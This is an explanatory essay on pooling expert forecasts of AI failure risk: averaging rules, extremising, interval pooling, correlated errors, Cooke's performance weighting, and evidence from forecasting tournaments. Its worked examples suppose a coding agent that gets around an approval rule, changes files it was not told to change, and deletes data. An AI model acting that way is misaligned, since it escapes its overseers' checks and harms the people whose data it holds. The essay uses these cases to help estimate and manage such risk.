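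Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model to separate bias, noise and information in four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex Bayesian methods also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew. The mean, the trimmed mean, the median and averages on a transformed scale all treat disagreement as noise, even when it comes from knowledge that only some forecasters have.

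Every average can be far too low when experts have different evidence. Suppose the database failure normally has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year. One engineer has noticed that the agent sometimes gets around the approval rule, and raises her estimate to 1%. Another has noticed that last month's backups are incomplete, and also says 1%. Each fact multiplies the odds by about ten. If the facts are independent evidence, someone who knew both should multiply the odds by about a hundred and say roughly 9%, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 1%.

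The organiser can't tell from the numbers alone which situation a panel is in. At best, very large disagreement shows that some noise is present, and one of the Bayesian methods uses the size of the disagreement to set a lower limit on the noise. The organiser can learn much more by asking the expert who said 10% to explain why.

If an expert who answered 10% meant 0.10%, or thought the question covered the agent's whole lifetime, the organiser can correct the answer. If the expert knows that the backups have the same password as the live database, everyone should hear this and estimate again. Automatic trimming would have removed the 10% in both cases.

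If the others hear the lone expert's reason and still don't accept it, the organiser could ask how likely it is that the lone expert is right. If the answer is 1 in 20, and the chance of the failure is 10% if the lone expert is right and 0.1% otherwise, the pooled estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. This is a linear pool with unequal weights and a stated justification for them.

### Extremising

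Some researchers push the pooled probability further from 50%, which they call *extremising*. The usual formula is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. Values of a above 1 move the probability towards 0 or 1.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 can help. One reason is that noise in the individual estimates pulls their mean away from the ends of the scale. The other is that careful forecasters moderate their answers because they know they are missing information, but the group has more information than any one member. If everyone says 60% from different evidence, a person with all the evidence could be much more confident. The second reason also applies to the median.

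Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a on 80 two-option questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value for the mean was 2.43, which improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the median it was 1.78, which improved the score from 0.176 to 0.160. The less expert group's estimates needed more extremising (3.08 for the mean), but they then scored 0.139, better than the more expert group's. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, since the researchers chose a on the same questions they scored.

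Other work supports the idea for political events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events using a one-parameter formula, which did better than several common rules. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) offers a theory in which forecasters disagree because they use different parts of the information.

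The formula is dangerous for rare failures. With a = 2.43, the database panel's mean of 2.2% becomes about 1 in 9,600. With a = 1.78, the panel's median of 0.1% becomes about 1 in 220,000, which is less than a twentieth of the lowest answer anyone gave. Tests on elections and resignations are very weak evidence for such a correction.

The trouble is that the formula assumes that people with no information say 50%. An engineer who knows nothing special about an agent would more likely start from how often such failures happen. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* gives a more general formula,

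t(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ),

in which γ does the work of a and δ shifts the result up or down. To push estimates away from a base rate b instead of from 50%, one can set δ to (b/(1 − b)) raised to the power 1 − γ. With γ = 1.78 and a base rate of 0.1%, the database panel's geometric mean of odds rises from 0.26% to 0.53%. Pushing away from 50% with the same strength would have lowered it to about 1 in 41,000.

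An organiser who wants to extremise therefore needs to know the experts' starting point, and should ask the experts for it before they see the details of the case. The organiser also needs outcomes from which to estimate a, the strength of the correction. Baron and colleagues have found data for which the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already too extreme. A panel on unprecedented AI failures has no such outcomes, so I would leave its answers as they are.

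### Pooling ranges

When experts give whole probability distributions, the linear pool averages their probabilities for each possible value. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, gives the variance of the result as

average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

The pooled range therefore gets wider as the experts' central estimates move apart.

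In quantile averaging, the organiser instead averages the experts' 5th percentiles to get the pooled 5th percentile, and does the same for the medians and 95th percentiles. This is easy because nobody has to work out a full distribution from three numbers. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the variance of the result doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are and is never larger than the average of the experts' variances.

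Suppose two experts give normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4. Each expert's 90% interval is about 3.3 wide. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution centred on 2 with the same standard deviation, so its 90% interval is also about 3.3 wide, from about 0.4 to 3.6. The linear pool has two humps, and its 90% interval is about 6.6 wide, from about −1.3 to 5.3.

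If these numbers are base-10 logarithms of deletions per million tasks, the experts' central estimates are 1 and 10,000 deletions per million. The quantile average gives a range of about 2 to 4,400, and the linear pool gives a range of about 0.05 to 190,000.

The reason the experts disagree determines which interval has the right coverage. If one of them is right, the linear pool's interval contains the truth 90% of the time and the quantile average's interval only 36% of the time. If their errors cancel out and the truth follows the distribution centred on 2, the quantile average's interval contains the truth 90% of the time, while the linear pool's interval is much wider than necessary and contains it 99.9% of the time.

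The linear pool can be too wide even if every expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard normal distribution, and each expert knows the value of a different part. Each expert's 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time, but the linear pool's 90% interval contains it 99% of the time, and the quantile average's 98%. Adding the two known parts would give the exact quantity, but neither rule does this.

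This is an instance of the general result that a linear pool of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit Stephen Hora with the 2004 proof, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) found the same problem for probabilities of single events. To correct it, they pass the pooled distribution through a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can make the pool narrower or wider. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the curve's two parameters have to come from training data. A panel on AI failures usually has no such data, though weather forecasters have plenty.

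Trimming is a cruder way to adjust the width of the linear pool. Removing the distributions with the highest and lowest means narrows it, while removing those in the middle widens it.

### What happens to real experts' intervals

The linear pool does better in practice than the theory suggests, because most experts are overconfident and its wider distributions compensate for this. Cooke compared the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. For each study he tested whether the true values were plausible given the pooled distributions. A perfectly calibrated rule would fail this test at the 5% level in two or three studies by chance. The equal-weight linear pool failed in two, and quantile averaging failed in 28.

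The quantile averages were narrower, and therefore more informative, than the linear pools, but they were often wrong. In one study with six experts and 20 test questions, the p-value (where low values mean a poor fit) was 0.88 for the linear pool and about 2 in 10 billion for quantile averaging.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, recommend averaging quantiles rather than probabilities. They show that the two methods have the same mean and that the quantile average is always narrower. They also compare the methods on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

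The disagreement probably comes from using different kinds of experts. According to *Forecast combinations*, the calibration of a linear pool depends on how many forecasts it combines, how overconfident they are and how far apart their central values are. Economists who follow the same published statistics may differ by about a percentage point, whereas AI experts can differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging the AI experts' quantiles would hide this spread.

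Studies of simple intervals also show that the results of pooling depend heavily on the experts' overconfidence. Markus Glaser, Thomas Langer and Martin Weber asked traders and students for 90% intervals. Individuals' intervals contained the correct answer 33% of the time on general knowledge and only 22% of the time on economics and finance. When later researchers averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds across groups of up to 64 people, the resulting intervals still contained the correct answer far less than 90% of the time. Using the lowest and highest bound in each group raised this to 100%, but made the intervals so wide that they were nearly useless.

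In data from Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, the intervals should have contained the true value 80% of the time. Averaging the bounds, taking their medians, and using a linear pool of fitted bell curves all gave coverage of 65% or less. A compromise, which takes the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds, worked much better and had 81.5% coverage with groups of eight.

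But the quartile rule is not always best. David Budescu and Ning Du had business students predict share prices, and the students' 90% intervals already contained the true price 82% of the time. The quartile rule made their ranges too wide, and the median of the bounds did best. An organiser who hasn't tested the experts can't know which case applies. For a severe failure, a range that is too wide is usually less dangerous than one that is too narrow.

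### Errors that experts share

Pooling reduces errors only to the extent that they differ. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Pooling the estimates of ten experts whose errors correlate at r = 0.5 is only as precise as pooling those of 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. A hundred such experts are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and a panel of any size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

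| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a small correlation between experts' errors limits the benefit of a large panel. If the errors of the 120 experts who rated "dangerous capabilities" in the MIT and Queensland Delphi correlated at only 0.1, their average rating would be about as accurate as that of nine experts with independent errors.

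The malware panel may be a more extreme case. Murray and colleagues had split the experts into two discussion groups. The three high answers came from one group and the two low answers from the other. If the members of each group shared their errors completely, the five answers would be worth only 1/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.9, independent answers.

The effect on reliability depends on where the shared error comes from. If it comes from the discussion, for example because one persuasive member misread the question, a second panel will probably give a different answer, and the organiser will notice. Several small groups are then better than one large one. If the errors of experts in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts in one group provide as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Two groups of five provide as much as 3.3, provided the groups' errors are independent.

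If the whole field shares an error, for example because everyone has read the same incident reports, a second panel will repeat it and no pooling rule can correct it. If every expert says 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 1 in 100,000, however large the panel is. Extremising would move the estimate further from the truth.

Shared errors also undermine the main advantage of the linear pool, which is that its ranges widen when experts disagree. A shared error causes no disagreement, so it doesn't widen the range. As *Forecast combinations* notes, a linear pool can stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident and too similar. An organiser can reduce the problem by recruiting people with different sources of evidence.

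### One number or the whole spread

Some researchers argue against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. Cooke cites Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, as one of them.

The malware panel's mean of 48.2%, for example, is not close to any expert's answer. Someone who reads only that figure won't learn that the experts disagreed about whether the AI model would help much, which may be the workshop's most useful finding. Similarly, the database panel's figure of 2.2% could have come from five experts who all said about 2%, but four of the five said 1% or less.

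The usual argument for pooling is that a company must either release an agent or hold it back. A manager who looks at five estimates and then decides has pooled them informally, perhaps by trusting the most impressive expert. A risk model also needs a number at each step to produce a total.

Both sides have a point, and the organiser can often satisfy them by working out the decision separately for each expert. With a possible loss of $10 million, the estimates from the five members of the database panel imply expected losses of $1 million, $100,000, $10,000, $10,000 and $1,000 a year. If a safeguard costs $500 a year, it is worth buying on every estimate, so the organiser doesn't need to pool them. If it costs $50,000, it is worth buying on two experts' estimates but not on the other three, so the decision depends on the pooling rule, and the manager should know this.

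The linear pool suits decisions based on expected losses better than the other rules do, because only its expected loss equals the average of the experts' separate expected losses, here $224,200. This justifies using it as the default for severe failures, as long as someone has checked the highest answers for mistakes.

The organiser should also pool as late as possible. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance while another gives each 1%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which average about 1 in 20,000. If the organiser averages the estimates for each step first and then multiplies, the result is 5.5% to the fourth power, or about 1 in 110,000. Averaging first ignores the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is pessimistic about all of them.

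New evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose two experts put the probability of a failure at 1% and 10%, and then a warning sign appears that multiplies the odds by ten. If each expert updates and the organiser then takes the mean, the result is 30.9%. If the organiser takes the mean first and then updates it, the result is 36.8%. The geometric mean of odds gives 25.1% in either order, and statisticians call a pooling method with this property "externally Bayesian". This is a reason to use the geometric mean of odds when the evidence keeps changing, though it doesn't show that 25.1% is closer to the truth.

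Publishing every expert's estimate, without names, lets readers apply whichever pooling rule they prefer. The organiser should still choose the main rule before the first round. Someone who chooses it after seeing the database panel's answers can report anything from 0.1% to 2.2% and defend it with a respectable method. A developer that wants to release its agent has an obvious reason to prefer the median.

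## Testing, training and weighting the experts

With equal weights, the database panel's lone 10% estimate counts the same whether it came from the best judge of probabilities or the worst. The organiser has to ask the experts questions with known answers to find out which of them judge well. The results can help the organiser train the experts, weight them, or decide how far to trust the panel.

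### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The average Brier score rewards two separate skills. Suppose 100 companies start using AI agents and 20 of them have a serious incident within a year. One expert gives every company a 20% chance. Another gives 50% to 30 companies, of which 15 have an incident, and 7% to the other 70, of which five do. Both experts are well calibrated, but the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.12, because the second can tell risky companies from safe ones. In general,

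mean Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where b is the share of events that happen, and resolution is how much the actual frequency varies between the groups of questions that received different probabilities. The last term depends only on the questions, so Brier scores are comparable only between experts who answered the same ones.

For ranges, the simplest score is interval coverage, or the hit rate, but ten ranges are too few to measure it reliably. An expert whose true coverage is 90% will get seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time, and one whose true coverage is 70% will get nine or ten hits about 15% of the time. An expert with no knowledge of the subject can also get a 90% hit rate by making nine ranges absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow.

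The interval score prevents this by charging for width. For a 90% range it is

width + 20 × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range),

and lower is better. Suppose a coding agent damages a configuration file in 1 task out of 500. An expert whose range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a width of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and misses by 0.3, for a score of 7. An expert who said 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 has a width of 3 and no miss, for a score of 3.

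### Too few events at 1 in 1,000

Calibration is very hard to test for small probabilities. If an expert gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 3,000 independent events, about three should happen. If exactly three do, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. An 80% chance of telling a true rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 500 would require about 9,000 resolved questions, while participants in the Great Barrier Reef study answered 21.

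The Brier score adds to the problem because it squares differences that are already tiny. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, an expert who says 1 in 100,000 scores worse than one who gives the true value by about 0.000001 per question on average, or 0.003 over 3,000 questions. Saying 20% instead of 10% about a single event that doesn't happen raises the score by 0.03, ten times as much. Averaging Brier scores over a mixed set of questions therefore hardly tests the small probabilities. The logarithmic score, −ln p for the outcome that occurs, is more sensitive, though it can't make up for a lack of events. When an event occurs, the penalty is 6.9 points for an expert who gave it 1 in 1,000 and 11.5 points for one who gave it 1 in 100,000.

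Asking experts about rates is more practical than asking them about single events. If a company has logs of 100,000 agent tasks, a failure that occurs in 1 task out of 1,000 will appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. The organiser can immediately check an expert's range against that rate, and ten such questions test knowledge of small probabilities better than thousands of questions about single events. This only works for failures common enough to appear in the logs. If a failure has never occurred, the organiser has to infer the expert's skill from other questions.

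### Training

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of training in *Training for Calibration* (1980). In each session, participants answered 200 questions with two possible answers, gave the probability that each answer was right, and then received detailed feedback on their calibration. They improved considerably over 11 sessions, but almost all of the gain came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result.

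The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence, because it assigned forecasters to training at random and scored them on real events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports on a course that took less than an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar things had happened before and to review their mistakes. Over four yearly tournaments, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% better than the control group's. The gain is small, roughly the difference between 0.20 and 0.18, but training ten experts this way would cost at most $3,000 at $300 an hour.

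Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters in three years of the same tournaments were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and that training reduced this. Because the data come from the same tournaments, the result is not an independent replication. In a laboratory experiment on art history, Eric Stone and Ryan Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's probabilities improved their calibration but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Teaching them about the art improved that ability but made them more overconfident.

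Practice on general questions seems to carry over only partly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. An experiment by Roger Cooke and colleagues, described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), also suggests that skill depends on the subject. Teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than its students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general questions. An individual's results on the general questions did not predict their results in their own field.

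An hour of practice on general questions is probably useful, since people may give overly narrow ranges on every subject. But it can't teach experts how often AI agents delete data. Questions with two possible answers only require probabilities between 50% and 100%, so they give no practice with probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000. Practice questions about failure rates in company logs would be closer to the panel's real task, though how much they would help is unknown.

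### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's *classical model*, which he developed in the 1980s, turns test results into weights. Each expert answers a set of seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest.

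The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit these expected shares. With N seeds, actual shares s₁ to s₄ and expected shares p₁ to p₄, the organiser calculates

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

and the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. This is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, so higher scores are better.

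Suppose that ten true values fall 2-3-3-2 across the bins. Then

D = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2,

and the calibration score is about 0.10. Some other patterns show how steeply the score falls:

| True values in each bin | Inside the 90% range | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-4-1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2-3-3-2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0-10-0-0 | 10 of 10 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
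| 4-1-1-4 | 2 of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten seeds. In the third row, every range contains the truth but every median is too high, a bias that a hit rate would not show.

Vague experts can be well calibrated, so the model also has an information score. For each seed, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that lies in bin k of an expert's answer, the information score is the average over the seeds of

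Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert whose values are spread as evenly as possible, at 5, 50 and 95, scores zero. Values of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and values of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76. For failure rates, which can span several orders of magnitude, the organiser should measure the interval on a logarithmic scale.

An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets zero weight. Every other expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The organiser uses these weights in a linear pool. Suppose the expert with the 1-4-4-1 pattern has an information score of 0.6, the one with 2-3-3-2 has 1.5, and the one with 4-1-1-4 has 2.5. The products are about 0.50, 0.15 and 0.00001, so the weights are 77%, 23% and practically zero. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because information scores vary by small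 factors and calibration scores by factors of thousands.

The organiser scores the pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Most experts do badly on these tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies had a calibration score above 0.05, though most panels had one or two who did. In the typical study, the best expert's score was at least 10,000 times the worst's.

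With ten seeds, however, a small difference in performance can change the weights a lot. If one true value in the 2-3-3-2 pattern had fallen just inside the expert's range instead of just below it, the pattern would have been 1-4-3-2 and the calibration score 0.31 instead of 0.10. That one answer would have tripled the expert's weight before rescaling. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe consider ten seeds too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten seeds can identify a poorly calibrated expert, such as the one with the 4-1-1-4 pattern, but they can't rank two fairly good experts.

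### Do the weights beat equal weights?

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out, those comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and scored the results with the same formula that determined the weights.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing one. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised.

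Cooke's main reply is that leaving out one seed at a time is unfair to his method, because removing a seed makes the experts who did badly on it look better. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each deserves a weight of one half, and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the organiser removes a tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Over ten tosses, this makes the method look about a hundred times worse than it should.

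The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it. Weights of four to one would also do worse than equal weights on new tosses of a fair coin, because half the outcomes would have been given a probability of 0.68 and half 0.32. Over ten new tosses, the likelihood would be about half that of equal weights. Estimating weights from little data therefore does make predictions worse, but this twofold loss is much smaller than a hundredfold one.

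To reduce the bias, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible way of dividing the seeds. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies (p = 0.001). Colson and Cooke also describe a larger analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who used every possible size of training set and found an advantage in 45 of 62 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80% test to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage in an analysis of 28 studies but no significant difference when they expanded it to 40, although Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those of the standard software.

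These comparisons score a pool by multiplying its calibration by its information, and the advantage of Cooke's weights comes from information. In the 49 studies, pools with Cooke's weights had a lower average calibration score on the test questions than equally weighted pools (0.43 against 0.54), but their ranges were clearly narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. With ten seeds, however, each test set has only two questions, far too few to show whether 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The trade-off is less attractive for a severe AI failure, where overly narrow ranges are the greater danger.

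Cooke's weights also improve central estimates only modestly. Cooke and colleagues compared several methods with a simple average of the experts' medians. Pooling the full distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.46. Using Cooke's weights instead raised this factor to 1.65, a further factor of only 1.13, even though the weights were tested on the same seeds used to set them. Most of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the full distributions.

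The effect of Cooke's weights also varied widely between panels. In the 49 studies, they roughly doubled the combined score on test questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but raised it by only about 20% otherwise. In one study of surgical procedures, they cut the combined score by more than half.

Equal weights would be the obvious choice if the differences between experts were just luck. In the 2019 paper, Cooke and colleagues tested whether they were. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to made-up experts, so that no made-up expert could be consistently good or bad, and they repeated this 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. Some experts are therefore consistently better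 than others within a set of seed questions. Whether they are also better on the questions the panel was set up to answer depends on how similar those are to the seed questions.

### Honest answers

Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report what they believe on each question. Cooke answers that they do in the long run, over large sets of questions. With ten seed questions, they may not. An expert who knew all ten answers would score best by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low, to get the 1-4-4-1 pattern.

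A scoring rule such as the Brier score, applied to each question separately, would avoid this. Cooke objects that adding up such scores can hide bad calibration. An expert who gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss scores 0.25 each time, so their total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is true, but in the run of 100 heads, a second expert who gave heads a probability of 90% would have had a better score of 0.01 per toss. The Brier score therefore still identifies the better forecaster if the panel includes one.

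The choice matters less if the organiser uses the seeds only to identify experts with serious problems, which would be a sensible use of ten seeds on an AI panel. The organiser can also publish the pooled judgements with and without performance weights, and explain any large difference between them.

### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but organisers often choose seeds that depend on the same thing, such as one economic indicator in several countries. A single surprise can then make all of an expert's answers wrong in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the seeds were strongly dependent, instead of the expected 5%. It also estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in each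 of three real studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though this depends on how one models the dependence.

Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to fewer than about 15 independent seeds.

Calleo's simulations also suggest leaving out the step that optimises the cut-off. Without a cut-off, Cooke's weights reduced the error on new questions by about 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the error ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. Calleo designed the simulated experts' flaws, so the figures may not apply to real panels, but a cut-off that gives nearly all the weight to one or two people plausibly wastes what the others know.

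### Seed questions for AI failures

Good seed questions resemble the questions the panel has to answer. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices and asked experts to predict future ones. Cooke and colleagues describe a seed question from a study of food-borne illness that would be easy to adapt for AI. Experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 were positive for Salmonella. The correct number was 200, or 1.8%. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200.

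For the coding agent, similar seeds could be:

- In how many of 100,000 logged tasks did the agent change a file it had no instruction to change?
- In what percentage of those cases did an engineer notice within an hour?
- In how many of next month's 500 security tests will the agent try to get around an approval rule?
- What percentage of the company's attempts to restore a backup failed last year?
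- How many cases of agents deleting data will a named incident database add next quarter?

These questions cover different steps on the way to a permanent loss of data, so an organiser can see whether an expert understands the agent but not the backups. Their answers also depend on different causes. Ten questions about benchmark scores would be easier to write, but a single unexpectedly capable model could make an expert's answers to all ten too low.

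Experts must not be able to look up the answers to the seed questions. They can't look up unpublished logs or the results of tests that haven't been run yet, but a developer's employees may already know the results. A developer could also choose seeds on which the more optimistic experts do well. An independent organiser should therefore choose the seeds, and fix the list before seeing anyone's estimates of the main risk. The supply of questions is a smaller problem if the panel members are language models, since they can answer thousands of seeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models.

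All these seed questions concern fairly common events. An expert could estimate very accurately how often an agent edits the wrong file and still be badly wrong about a disaster that has never happened. The best available evidence on whether accuracy carries over from common events to unprecedented ones comes from forecasts of AI progress and existential risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

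In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-month tournament, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy because they wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

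After months of discussion, experts on AI and superforecasters still largely disagreed about the risk from AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely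 events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

Here too, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule of extending current trends.

The questions on AI produced the largest surprises. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad:

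| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they always occurred together, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups clearly underestimated progress, but it is less clear how badly calibrated they were, because even well-calibrated forecasters will occasionally see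 an outcome they rated at 2.3% occur.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology, where they were too optimistic, so the results don't show that experts are better judges of technology in general. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median expert predicted a 2024 price of $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01. Experts may expect faster progress in whatever field they work in, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on green technology.

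### LEAP so far

LEAP has a much shorter record. It began in summer 2025, and many of its questions won't have answers until 2030 or later. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report on the panel's fourth wave, says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That would be the same error as in the 2022 tournament. But this is an early impression, not a score, and we can infer little from it about the panel's estimates of harm.

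The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in which the panel again answered a question from the first wave. Repeating a question shows how opinions change, but a panel can revise its answers many times without becoming more accurate.

The same wave included a question about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR later said, in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An organiser who can't tell whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 60 can't score a forecast that depends on the difference. A question about AI should therefore specify in advance what happens if the test becomes too easy.

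### From short-term accuracy to long-range risk

Trusting the participants who did best on the near-term questions would not have settled the disagreement about extinction in the 2022 tournament. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour high or low estimates.

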